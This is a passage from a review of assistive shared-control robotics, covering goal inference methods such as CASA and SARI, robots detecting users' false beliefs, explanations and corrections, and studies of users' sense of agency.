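Zurek and colleagues first tested CASA by operating a simulated seven-joint arm themselves, using six keys to move the hand and two to turn it. The robot knew two goals, one green and one purple. In one task, the operator moved toward the green goal. The robot's confidence in that goal rose and its share of control grew gradually, much as with distance-based blending. In the other two tasks, the robot did not know the operator's goal, which was a red goal in one and a place to pour from a cup in the other. Both paths passed near the green goal, so distance-based blending took control and pulled the arm toward it. In the red-goal task, CASA rated green slightly above purple, but neither score was high enough to give the robot any control. After the robot learned the new goals, its confidence in them rose during the movement and it began to help.

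Eleven people, most with a technical background, then did the same three tasks without assistance, with blending and with CASA. They gave five demonstrations of each new goal and repeated those tasks. Zurek and colleagues counted key presses and measured how far each movement strayed from a reference movement participants had seen beforehand.

With the known goal, CASA took far fewer key presses than no assistance (*p* < 0.0001) and did about as well as blending. With the unknown goals, before learning, CASA was practically the same as no assistance, as intended, and it took less effort (*p* = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (*p* = 0.005) than blending. Once the robot had learned the goals, CASA reduced effort on both tasks compared with no assistance, but it made the movement more efficient only for pouring. Blending also looked efficient at pouring by that measure, apparently because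 it forced people smoothly to the wrong place and kept them from pouring at all.

Participants rated CASA poorly on the unknown tasks until it had learned them. They were asked whether the robot understood the task, saved effort and was useful, and a robot that only avoids interfering does none of these things. They were not asked how much in control they felt.

CASA did much worse in a test by another group. Jonnavittula and colleagues had ten people use a real arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup into it and stir it. When people first poured, the robot knew only how to drop the lemon, and when they first stirred, it knew only how to drop and pour. The experimenters capped the robot's control weight at 0.6. On both new tasks CASA's average confidence stayed close to the cap, and people took longer than without assistance. All three tasks involve taking an object to the same pan, which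 may have made the known tasks look like good explanations of people's commands. The researchers also programmed their own version of CASA to compare with their system, SARI, so the original might have done better.

SARI has no list of goals. It trains a neural network to distinguish the user's past movements from randomly distorted copies, and gives control back to the user when the current command doesn't resemble anything they have done before. It returned control on the new tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

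Jonnavittula and colleagues also prove, for a simple model of their system, that errors are largest when a new goal is close to a known one but not identical to it. If the robot is certain that the user wants the known goal and has a weight of 0.6, and the two goals are 10 cm apart, the hand settles 6 cm from where the user wants it. This pull toward the known goal hinders a user who wants a spoon lying 10 cm from a mug, but it helps a user who wants the mug and misremembers its position by 10 cm, because it brings the hand to within 4 cm of the mug.

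### Letting a language model propose the goals

A longer list of goals reduces the number of commands that fit none of them. In the September 2026 method by Fu and colleagues, a language model proposes household goals such as "open the oven" from a description of the scene and of what the user has done so far. The method is a particle filter, which represents uncertainty by a changing set of weighted particles, each a possible goal.

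The robot queries the model many times in parallel and groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates that a further proposal would have at least a 95 percent chance of repeating an earlier one. The estimate is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of proposals and *f*₁ is the number of goals proposed only once. With 40 proposals, for example, the robot can stop if two goals have come up just once. It discards those two, and the others start with weights in proportion to how often the model proposed them. An unusual goal is therefore likely to be missing from the list even if the model thought of it.

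The robot then compares the user's joystick input, averaged over one second, with the movement it would make for each goal. It multiplies each goal's weight by exp(κ(cos θ + 1)), where θ is the angle between the input and that movement, and κ sets how fast the weights change. With κ = 1, an input that points along the movement for the oven and at a right angle to the movement for the sponge multiplies the ratio of the oven's weight to the sponge's by about 2.7. No weight can exceed 0.95, so the robot never becomes certain of one goal.

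Users can always override the robot, because the robot's share of control is 0.1 when a goal's weight exceeds 0.8 and zero otherwise. If the user and the robot push in opposite directions at 8 cm per second, the arm still moves the user's way at 6.4 cm per second. The user alone opens and closes the gripper. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model uses that failure in making its next proposals. This test is coarser than CASA's score. When the movements for two goals point in opposite directions, no input can be more than 90 degrees from both, so on a crowded table some goal will nearly always pass.

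Eleven of the study's twelve participants preferred the method to plain teleoperation and two other kinds of assistance. They steered less with it, but succeeded about as often and took about as long as with plain teleoperation. In the third of three tabletop scenes, the robot started with no prepared skills and wrote new ones after watching the user. All participants succeeded by their third attempt. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, since they repeated the scene only with this method.

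### An unexplained command from a mistaken user

In these studies, participants knew what they were reaching for and could see where it was. A command that fit no goal on the robot's list therefore always meant that the list was incomplete, and returning control to the user was always right.

The same rule gives full control to a user who is acting on a false belief. If the mug is the only goal on the list and the user steers away from it toward where the mug used to be, CASA's score falls and the arm goes where the user steers. This does little harm on a bare table, but it matters more if the user is about to put a pan down on a stove they wrongly think is off. The request for demonstrations doesn't help either, because a user who complied before noticing the mistake would teach the robot to reach for an empty spot.

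CASA is also slow to help a user who has corrected a false belief. In the example above, suppose the detour of 12 came from four steps toward the cup's old place, and the user now sees the cup and moves straight to it. The detour stays at 12 while *t* grows, so the score reaches 1 only after four correct steps, and the robot begins to help after that. But the robot doesn't pull toward the wrong place in the meantime, whereas hindsight optimization may.

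If a bowl now stands where the mug was, the command fits the bowl and CASA's confidence is high. The check detects a false belief only if the resulting command fits none of the goals the robot knows, which happens less often as the list of goals grows. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed the confidence score on which CASA builds. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, they warn that a robot with many hypotheses can usually find one that explains any single input fairly well.

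The opposite rule is to treat an unexplained command as a mistake and resist it. This would protect the user at the stove, but it would also block the person who wants to wipe up the spill, and Belsare and colleagues' frustration ratings suggest that person would find it frustrating.

Which rule does less harm depends partly on how often each problem occurs. Suppose the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of goals on one occasion in 20, and the user has a relevant false belief on one in 100. If both problems produce unexplained commands equally often, such a command is five times as likely to come from a missing goal as from a false belief. Blocking it would make sense only if letting a mistake through did more than five times as much harm as obstructing an informed user. If better cameras and language models cut missing goals to one occasion in 500, an unexplained command would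 instead be five times as likely to come from a false belief. No study has measured these rates, and they surely differ between a kitchen the robot has mapped for years and a hotel room.

### Evidence that could separate the two

More commands of the same kind won't show whether the user has a false belief or a goal the robot doesn't know. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more, and more varied, input, which in their experiments separated clumsy demonstrations from demonstrations of something the robot had no concept of. But they acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of the person, and a robot that overlooks a user's false belief has a wrong model of that person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that behavior doesn't reveal what people want without assumptions about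 how they plan, and that watching them in many tasks may not help. A user who misremembers where the mug is will aim at the same empty spot from every starting point, as would someone who wants to wipe that spot.

Commands toward several different objects are more useful when the user is wrong about the controls. Someone who underestimates the arm's momentum will overshoot the cup, the bottle and the drawer handle, and it is unlikely that an unlisted goal lies just beyond each one.

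The robot needs hypotheses about beliefs as well as goals to use any such evidence. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) shows how an observer can infer both together by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of goal, initial belief and actual situation. The robot can then compare "wants the mug and thinks it is on the left" with "wants something unlisted on the left". *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds the possibility that people confuse similar goals or carry out an action they hadn't planned. The number of combinations grows fast. The 2024 model builds each belief by distributing a fixed number of units of probability among the possible situations, so four situations and three units give 20 possible beliefs. With five goals, that makes 400 combinations of goal, belief and situation.

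If the robot doesn't model what the user believes, it may discard the user's true goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a particle filter that infers which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The filter drops "pink" when the person stacks a *t* on the *p*, since that would be a poor way to spell "pink". But a person who had misread the *p* might still be trying to spell "pink".

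The user's actions on arrival can reveal the goal. Someone who wanted the mug will probably stop or start searching at the empty spot, while someone who wanted to wipe the table will start wiping. The robot can safely wait for this evidence only when the movement is harmless. Repetition also helps distinguish the two, because a person who has found the spot empty is unlikely to go back there every day. SARI learns from repetition, and after six attempts it could take over much of the work of opening a drawer. However, a user with a lasting misconception about the controls would repeat the error, and SARI would learn to imitate it.

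The robot can use what the user has seen to distinguish a false belief from an unfamiliar goal before the arm moves. In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), when a person reaches for the wrong box, the system infers that they have a false belief if they missed an earlier change, and that they want to throw the box away if they saw the change.

The robot can also ask. "Do you want the mug?" distinguishes the two users at the bare patch of table, because the mistaken one says yes while steering away from the mug. Deciding when to ask is harder. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that asks when its uncertainty among the possible goals outweighs the disruption of interrupting, which is greatest just after the last question. In the example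 with the cup and the bottle, a robot that gave the cup a probability of 0.95 would have little such uncertainty and would probably stay silent, although neither goal explained the movement. CASA's score would be low in that situation, so it could trigger a question. When a mistake could do harm, asking is a better response to a low score than immediately returning control.

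## Telling the user what is wrong and letting the user correct the robot

When a user steers toward a bare patch of table, asking "Do you want the mug?" can reveal their goal but doesn't tell them that someone has moved the mug. The robot can tell them, but its own record of the room may also be out of date, so the user needs a way to correct it. Researchers in automated planning call this process of finding differences between the user's and the robot's pictures of the world, and removing them by explanation and correction, model reconciliation.

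Many earlier methods assumed that the robot already had a model of the user's beliefs. Besch and colleagues consider this unrealistic for an assistive robot, because users would have to spell out everything they believe. Their system, built at the German Aerospace Center, starts from the user's question instead. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup reveals that they expect it to know of such a cup. The robot then only has to find where its records differ.

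### From a question to the disagreement behind it

The system runs on an arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers the actions it considers possible, such as grasping a mug. The user starts an action by driving the robot's hand close to the object, and the user and robot complete it under shared control. If the robot doesn't offer an action the user expects, the user asks aloud why not.

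The robot searches three sets of records for the answer. Its object database lists known kinds of objects. Its world model lists the objects it has located and their states, such as a closed microwave. Its action model lists the conditions each action requires, which determine whether the action is available or blocked. A language model extracts the action and the object from the question and matches them to these records by meaning, so "greenish cup" can match an entry called "green_mug".

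Besch and colleagues classify disagreements by whether they concern an object or an action, and whether they concern general knowledge or the present scene. They add a fifth class for false alarms, where the robot can do what the user thinks it can't. The search goes through the records in four steps and stops when it finds an explanation:

| Search step | Example question | Explanation | Disagreement |
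|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object database | Why can't you grasp the pineapple? | The robot doesn't know this kind of object | Object, general |
| 2. Available actions | Why can't you grasp the apple? | The robot can grasp it | False alarm |
| 3. World model | Why can't you grasp the purple mug? | The robot knows such mugs but hasn't located one | Object, specific |
| 4. Blocked actions | Why can't you pour into the green mug? | According to its records, the robot isn't holding the thermos | Action, specific |
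| 4. Blocked actions | Why can't you cut the apple? | Cutting is neither available nor blocked, so the robot assumes it hasn't been trained to cut | Action, general |

In all five cases, the user is mistaken about the robot, regardless of who is right about the room. The explanation corrects that mistake, but it corrects the user's false belief about the room only if the user then believes the robot or looks again.

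### Changing the robot's record

Suppose the robot won't open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open. The user can accept this or object: "But the drawer is actually closed!" The language model then works out which entry the user is disputing and overwrites it. Opening the drawer is no longer blocked, so the robot offers that action.

An object missing from the robot's world model takes more work to correct, because the robot also needs the object's position. A vision-language model looks for the object in the camera image and, if it finds a match, suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view. If there is no match or the new view doesn't help, the robot adds the object to its world model and asks the user to drive the hand to the object to show where it is. Users can't usually fill gaps in the robot's general knowledge, since teaching it a new object or skill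 often takes an expert.

This procedure suits a robot with faulty perception and a user who can see the room, but it works badly when the user is wrong. Suppose a user opened the microwave earlier and hasn't noticed that a carer has closed it. The robot correctly says it is closed, the user insists it is open, and the robot changes its record. The robot may then offer to put a mug inside, and push the mug against the closed door. Besch and colleagues describe no check on what the user says about an appliance. The robot does check the camera image when the user reports a missing object, but it can still add the object if the check fails. A user who misremembers where the mug is could drive the robot's hand to a bare patch of table, and the robot would record a mug there.

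### Forty test episodes

Besch and colleagues first tried the system on the real arm, with the experimenters giving the commands, and the robot answered all their questions correctly. For a larger test, they collected 40 episodes, each with a photograph of a scene, a matching world model, a user's question and sometimes a follow-up objection. They ran each episode three times on a simulated copy of the robot. One of the researchers and a language model judged whether each answer matched the expected one.

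The explanations were right in 100 percent of runs when an object was missing from the world model, and in 78.8 percent when a condition for an action was unmet. Suggestions for recovering a missing object were right in 78.1 percent, and the errors seem to have come mostly from bad advice about where to move the wheelchair. A vision-language model given the same photographs but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tests, so common sense about a scene isn't enough to explain what a robot has recorded about it.

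Many of the errors about unmet conditions occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. With a dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92.4 percent. But the researchers wrote the dictionary after inspecting the failures and tested it on the same 11 episodes, so the gain may be smaller with new objects. The perfect score for missing objects comes from only 13 episodes. A system that failed in one situation out of ten would have about a one in four chance of handling 13 different situations correctly.

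The judges agreed closely, although the language model that judged the answers had also produced them. An answer counted as correct if it accurately reported the robot's records. The researchers ran no user study, so it isn't known whether users understand the explanations, notice their own mistakes or finish their tasks sooner. The system also can't yet handle several objects of the same type, such as the drawers of a kitchen counter.

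### Estimating what a person has seen

Users can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Someone steering confidently toward where a mug used to be has no reason to ask anything, so the robot has to speak first. To do that without commenting on everything, it must estimate what the user doesn't know.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (April 2026), a robot obtains this estimate by following a person around a house. The robot keeps its own map of the objects and a second map of where the person thinks they are. Whenever it sees the person, it works out their line of sight from the position of their hips and shoulders. It then updates the second map with every object on its own map that is in the person's field of view and not behind a wall. If it loses sight of the person, it assumes a plausible path between sightings and adds what they would have seen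 on the way.

The researchers tested this in a simulated house. A person leaves the house tidy, and most of the objects change places while they are out. The person comes back, walks through the rooms for about a minute, and then wants to do a task such as cooking or washing the dishes. The robot's estimate of where the person believed each object to be was off by about 36 cm on average, and more than a third of that error came from inaccuracies in the simulator. That is accurate enough to notice that a mug has moved to another room, but a mug that has moved 60 cm across a table would be a borderline case.

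The robot then lists the objects whose locations the person probably has wrong, and a language model picks out those that matter for the planned activity, which the robot already knows. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the model reasoned about each object separately, 77 percent of its notifications were relevant, but it mentioned only 41 percent of the relevant objects. When it processed the whole list at once, it mentioned 86 percent of the relevant objects, but only 56 percent of its notifications were relevant. For every 100 relevant objects, the first method would mention about 12 irrelevant ones and the second about 68.

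The researchers prefer the first method because they expect people to dislike irrelevant messages more than missing ones. That preference is reasonable for messages about a misplaced sponge, but not for warnings about a hot pan. A robot could use the stricter prompt for ordinary objects and the looser one for hazards.

The simulated person noticed everything in view, which is the best case for the system. A real person can walk past a mug that has been moved, not notice it, and still believe it is in its old place. The robot would record that they had seen it and say nothing. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

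### Deciding when a false belief matters

*MindHelper*, from June 2026, adds a test of whether the false belief is blocking the person's task. The robot keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After each observation, a control program chooses one of five steps: update a fact, update a person's belief, run the test, act, or do nothing. It can act only after the test finds that the person needs help.

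In simulated homes, the robot correctly did nothing in 99.9 percent of the episodes where nobody needed help. When someone did need help, it intervened at the right time in only about 36 percent of episodes and completed the task in 14.4 percent. GPT-5.4, an older general-purpose model that the researchers connected to the same simulator, completed 3.8 percent. Without the table of beliefs, the robot completed none. These figures include episodes in which the person had no false belief but hadn't stated a goal, so the success rate for false beliefs alone may differ.

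A robot can avoid every unwanted intervention by doing nothing. One model in the comparison never acted, and it still scored 50 out of 100 on a measure that averages the rates of correct intervention and correct silence. The robot with the belief table scored 67.8, and its main weakness is that it misses most of the occasions when someone needs help.

Waiting until a false belief blocks the task also suits a household helper better than a shared arm. If someone opens the wrong cupboard, the helper loses a few seconds by waiting. With a shared arm, the user would have to steer all the way to the empty spot, which may take many sips and puffs, and a user about to put a pan down on a hot stove would get the warning too late. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, argue that a robot should anticipate harmful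 false beliefs as well as detect them, and point out that acting while a person is absent can create such a belief. A robot that moves a mug while the user is away can therefore predict that the user will be wrong about where it is.

A robot can help someone with a false belief without telling them anything. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), the benchmark that preceded *MindHelper*, David leaves a mug on a table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. In the model answer, the robot is supposed to correct David's false belief, but the only actions listed are fetching the mug and handing it over. *GOMA* (2024) plans movements and speech together, treating speech as an action that changes what a person believes. *MIRROR* plans what to tell the user in assistive shared control.

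### Commands, claims and reasons

If the robot does speak, the user may not believe it. In the table-carrying study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot persuaded 79 percent of participants when it said it thought it knew the best way, fewer than when it gave a plain command. Comments such as "he thinks that he knows better than me" suggest that some participants resented the claim.

The researchers then tested two more groups of 52 people. In one, the robot dropped the "I think" and said that it knew the best way, and 90 percent switched. In the other, it gave its actual reason, that its forward-facing camera had to see the door, and 94 percent switched. Only the second result was significantly higher than the original 79 percent (*p* = 0.024). But the difference between 90 and 94 percent is about two people, so the study doesn't show that giving a reason persuades more people than making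 a confident claim.

The participants' comments are better evidence for giving reasons. One participant changed their choice after learning about the camera, explaining that they hadn't known about it when they formed their original preference. After the confident claim, by contrast, some participants said that the robot was wrong and that they didn't trust it. Average trust was somewhat higher with the reason than with the original claim, but the difference wasn't significant.

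Participants couldn't check what the robot said about its camera. The researchers contrast this with a driving study in which the message "There is an obstacle ahead" improved driving, while messages that only described what the car was doing made it worse. The driver could look up and see the obstacle. The wheelchair that told care-home residents "Stopping" also described only its own action, whereas "There is a box on your left" would have given them something to look for.

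The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) warns that robots' explanations don't always improve understanding or decisions. A command from the robot is the most reliable way to change what the user does, but it leaves the user's false belief in place and works just as well when the robot is wrong. If the robot instead gives a reason the user can check, the user can catch the robot's mistakes as well as their own.

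### Speaking or correcting silently

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, compared robots that told people about a change with robots that didn't. The 110 participants worked online with a simulated robot that tidied away a ball and a teddy bear. After they had learned where the toys were, fog hid the scene and the toys changed places. The robot asked which side to start on, and then did one of four things:

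- It told the participant about the swap and asked whether to take this toy or go to the other one.
- It told the participant about the swap and carried on with the toy it had found.
- It took the toy on the chosen side, saying that this was the object the participant had suggested.
- It went to the other side and said only that it was picking up the object.

Participants found both robots that mentioned the swap significantly more transparent than the two that didn't, meaning easier to understand and predict and closer to what they expected. They also said these robots better helped them understand what had changed. Asking for a decision in addition to announcing the swap made no significant difference to any rating. Trust differed significantly only between the robot that announced the swap and carried on and the one that ignored the participant's choice.

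The robot that ignored the participant's choice came close to correcting it silently. The toys had changed places, so the toy the participant wanted should have been on the other side. Yet participants rated this robot significantly lower than the one that informed and asked, even on whether it had picked up the toy they intended. Users may give a robot little credit for doing the right thing if they can't see why it was right. The comparison with silent correction is imperfect, because this robot asked for a choice and then disregarded it, and participants weren't steering it.

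Speech is slower than silent correction. Suppose the arm is moving at 10 cm per second toward the mug's old place, 30 cm to the left. If the robot needs two seconds to say "The mug is on your right now" and the user needs another second to react, the arm gets there before the user changes course. A wheelchair moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.5 m in those three seconds, so it has to brake before explaining. An arm above a bare table could slow down while the robot speaks.

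Messages also interrupt the user. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, note that too much communication can make a team perform worse, and propose a method for deciding whether and when to speak. *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (2021) argues that telling people everything annoys and distracts them, and selects messages by how relevant they are and what the person probably knows already. Well-chosen messages can help. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a sushi-making study by Buehler and colleagues in which people recovered much earlier from being unaware of something when a robot told them what they needed to know. A hidden human operator controlled that robot, however, so the study does not show that a robot can choose such messages itself.

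Some users can't easily answer. The German Aerospace Center's system relies on spoken questions and objections, which excludes people whose condition affects their speech. Others control an arm with their eyes, as in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), which examines how long users should have to look at something to select it. For these users, the robot could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drawer is closed, and accept a glance or a soft puff as the answer. It could also treat the next steering command as a reply. A user who hears that the mug is on the right and turns right has accepted the correction. But a user who keeps going left may have rejected the message, misheard it or not had time to react, so the robot should allow that time before treating continued steering as an informed refusal.

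None of these experiments measured how much in control users felt. Telling users about a mistake leaves the steering to them, so it should take less control away from them than moving the arm differently from what they commanded. In the rope-untangling study by Güler and colleagues, extra visual information didn't lower users' sense of control, but altered movements did.

### When neither side gives way

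When the user still disagrees after the robot has explained itself, the robots in these studies mostly defer. Besch and colleagues' robot rewrites its record, and the table-carrying robot adapts to a partner who ignores both its movements and its commands. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested their model on a user who asks for the ball, hears that the toys have changed places, and tells the robot to take the toy in front of it anyway. The robot complies, but its model continues to attribute a false belief to the user until the user can see that the robot is carrying the teddy bear.

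That user might also have understood and not cared which toy came first. A user who repeats a command after hearing the relevant fact may have an informed preference or may not believe the robot. To tell which, the robot has to find out whether the user accepts the fact. The user's answer to "The teddy bear is here. Do you want it first?" is clearer than a repeated command.

If they do disagree about a fact, the better witness depends on how each of them knows it. Say a drawer is as likely to be open as closed, and the robot's camera is right 90 percent of the time. It reports that the drawer is open, and the user says it is closed. If the user is looking at the drawer and people who do so are right 98 percent of the time, then, provided their errors are independent, the odds that the user is right are

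$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.90} \approx 5.4$$

so overwriting the robot's record makes sense. If the user is speaking from memory and is right only 70 percent of the time, the odds fall to about 0.26, and the robot is probably right. The methods for tracking what a person has seen could therefore help the robot decide when to believe the user as well as when to inform them. A second look by the camera would also help, but mainly from a different angle, since glare that misled it once may mislead it again.

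The robot should consider how bad each possible error would be, as well as the odds, because one error can be much worse than the other. If the user is wrong about which toy is where, complying wastes a few seconds and shows them the mistake. If they want to put a plastic bowl on a stove that they believe is off, odds of 5.4 to 1 in their favor still leave about a one-in-six chance that the bowl will melt. Holding the bowl above the counter while the user checks the dial is a minor delay by comparison.

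## Users who set the assistance or see the robot's guess

Whether users will put up with such a delay depends partly on how much they value steering the arm themselves. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied this in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, with ten people with spinal cord injuries who practised using an assistive arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. In the manual mode, users commanded every movement and rotation of the robot's hand. In the autonomous mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm grasped it. By the end of the study, the two modes took about the same time. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort but didn't make users correspondingly more satisfied.

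An earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives average scores of 2.19 for users of the manual mode and 2.00 for users of the autonomous mode, on a scale from −3 to 3. Each person used only one mode, so the scores come from different people, and nobody could say which mode they preferred. The difference is also less than a third of the standard deviation in the autonomous group. The study therefore gives no sign that autonomy made people happier, but it doesn't establish that they liked manual control better.

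People who had to give more commands were less satisfied, and the correlation was much stronger in the autonomous group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate a robot's poor performance less well than their own. The groups were so small that one or two unhappy people could have produced this pattern. If it holds more widely, a wrong override would reduce a user's goodwill toward the robot more than an equally serious mistake of their own would reduce their self-confidence.

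### Asking for more or less help

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let users adjust the assistance instead of choosing it for them. Their robot blended its command with the user's, and its weight α depended on its confidence *c* in the predicted goal:

$$\alpha(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & c < \theta_1 \\ \theta_3\,\dfrac{c-\theta_1}{\theta_2-\theta_1} & \theta_1 \le c \le \theta_2 \\ \theta_3 & c > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

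θ₁ is the confidence at which the robot begins to help, θ₂ is the confidence at which its weight stops rising, and θ₃ is its maximum weight. When users said "more" or "little less", an operator changed the three settings. Suppose θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. At a confidence of 0.5, the robot's weight is 0.3. A request for "more" would lower θ₁ and θ₂ by 0.1 and raise θ₃ by 0.1, increasing the weight to about 0.53.

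Seventeen people, four with spinal cord injuries, tried minimum, medium and maximum assistance and then adjusted the level themselves for two tasks. In one they reached for one of two objects to grasp it, and in the other they reached for one of two bowls with a spoon. In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people were slower at the level they chose than at the maximum by at least one standard error, and in 14 they needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not simply trying to save time or effort. But each average came from about three trials, so even if the two levels were equally fast, the chosen one would look that much slower by chance in roughly a fifth of the rounds, or about seven.

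The changes between the two tasks are better evidence. On the second task, participants without injuries reduced the assistance (*p* = 0.006), although they then performed worse. Those with injuries increased it (*p* = 0.020) and performed better. Four people can't represent everyone with a spinal cord injury, but the result is a reason not to base the assistance level for disabled users on able-bodied volunteers' preferences.

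### A dial for the robot's share

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni gave 24 people a dial to set α at any point during a grasp. Participants moved the hand of a seven-joint arm with a joystick. The robot was given the one correct object, and its commands always pointed straight at it. The joystick set the speed, and α affected only the direction. Even at α = 1, the user had to push the joystick, in any direction, to keep the arm moving.

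The researchers first tested, without the dial, whether people noticed differences in assistance and how the assistance felt. Participants grasped a small can twice in a row without being told the assistance levels, then said which grasp had involved more assistance. They tended to notice differences in α of 0.2 or more, but most judged levels 0.1 apart to be equal. After the second grasp in each pair, they also rated whether the arm had obeyed them and moved as they intended, and whether they had controlled it and caused its movement.

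All four ratings fell as the robot's share rose. Most of the drop came in the middle of the range, with no significant difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. A small share for the robot may therefore reduce users' sense of control only slightly. The statistical tests treat all 120 sets of ratings as independent, although each participant supplied five, but the differences were so large that a stricter test would probably give the same result.

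More assistance also shortened the hand's path. Across all grasps, people felt more in control when the path was longer (correlation of 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. The correlation doesn't show that doing well makes people feel less in control, because raising α straightened the path by design and separately lowered the ratings. In the moving-dot experiment by Wen and colleagues, help that improved students' performance made them feel more in control.

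Each participant then used the dial in eight grasps of a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average level was close to 0.5 in 53.6 percent of the 192 trials, close to 1 in 20.3 percent and exactly 0 in 4.7 percent. Participants didn't change the level during the grasp in two thirds of the trials, and changed it noticeably in only 15.6 percent. The dial started at 0.5 each time, so many people may have left it there. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention.

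When participants did choose an extreme, they picked nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, even though people had felt least in control at that level. The researchers had told them that time didn't matter, so they weren't in a hurry. This suggests that people will sometimes give up the feeling of control for an easier task. But participants rated their sense of agency only when the researchers had set the level, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the level themselves would protect that feeling.

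*Preserving Sense of Agency* gives some reason to think that setting the assistance might help users keep their sense of agency. In its fitted model, the sense of agency on a five-point scale was about 0.9 points lower than with direct steering when users had programmed an autonomous robot, and 1.9 points lower when the manufacturer had programmed it. But the 21 participants were mostly young women with little experience of robots, and they were judging descriptions of the robots.

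In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) had people push a powered wheelchair from a doorway into the next room. The software steered it toward each person's own average path, either all the way or mainly at the start and end, where accuracy mattered. Participants felt significantly more agency when the software steered mainly at the start and end, and their accuracy there was comparable. Because they walked behind the chair, the result may not apply to someone sitting in it.

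### What a rating of control measures

Psychologists distinguish between people's considered judgement that they caused something, which questionnaires measure, and their immediate feeling of having caused it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) explains that the feeling is usually measured through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they are. For example, a participant who presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later might judge the gap to be shorter. This would be hard to apply to continuous steering, which has no single action with a single result. *Preserving Sense of Agency* also cites doubts about whether such measures predict how people get on with a machine.

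Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement, which a robot could compute while it is helping. If the user pushes left and the robot would go straight ahead at the same speed, the angle is about 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. In their data, larger angles went with lower ratings of agency. The proposal is based on the comparator model, the theory that people feel less in control when an action's result differs from what they expected.

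However, a command isn't always a good guide to what the user expects. The Lunar Lander assistance often replaced players' key presses, yet they felt more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions. Measured by the angle, those replacements would have counted as lost control. A robot that tried to keep the angle small would also have to follow a user steering toward a mug's old position.

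Users' sense of control can also depend on things that neither an angle nor a rating of one movement measures. In *Control Without Control* (2026), users of robots that respond to indirect signals felt in control when the robot was intuitive and responsive and adapted to their preferences. They needed only a rough idea of how it would react. Mistakes such as offering a bite of food too early made them feel less in control.

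### Showing the inferred goal

Users may resist a robot less if they can see what it is trying to do. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare and colleagues gave 25 people the same blending assistance with and without feedback about the inferred goal. Participants put groceries on two shelves, and sorted three items from a cluttered table into recycling bins. A tablet or headphones presented either the robot's best guess (sparse feedback) or several candidates with their probabilities (rich feedback). After each task, participants chose the version they preferred:

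| Version | What the user saw or heard | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance only | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse auditory | The name of the object when the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | Names and probabilities above 40 percent | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes, names and probabilities for all objects | 52% | 16% |

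In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback significantly increased alignment, the share of time that the robot's guess matched the object the participant was supposed to move. The robot inferred goals the same way throughout, so the gain must have come from how people steered. Someone who sees a box around the wrong bottle can steer more clearly toward the right one.

The robot also changed its guess less often with feedback. Belsare and colleagues use the number of changes to measure how often users corrected the robot. This measure is indirect because it counts changes in the robot's estimate rather than joystick movements, but fewer changes suggest that users had less to correct.

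Showing the whole probability distribution did not consistently improve alignment or trust any further. In the cluttered sorting task, one participant "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Others found the rich spoken feedback distracting. Participants said they understood the robot's plan better and trusted the robot more with visual feedback than with spoken feedback.

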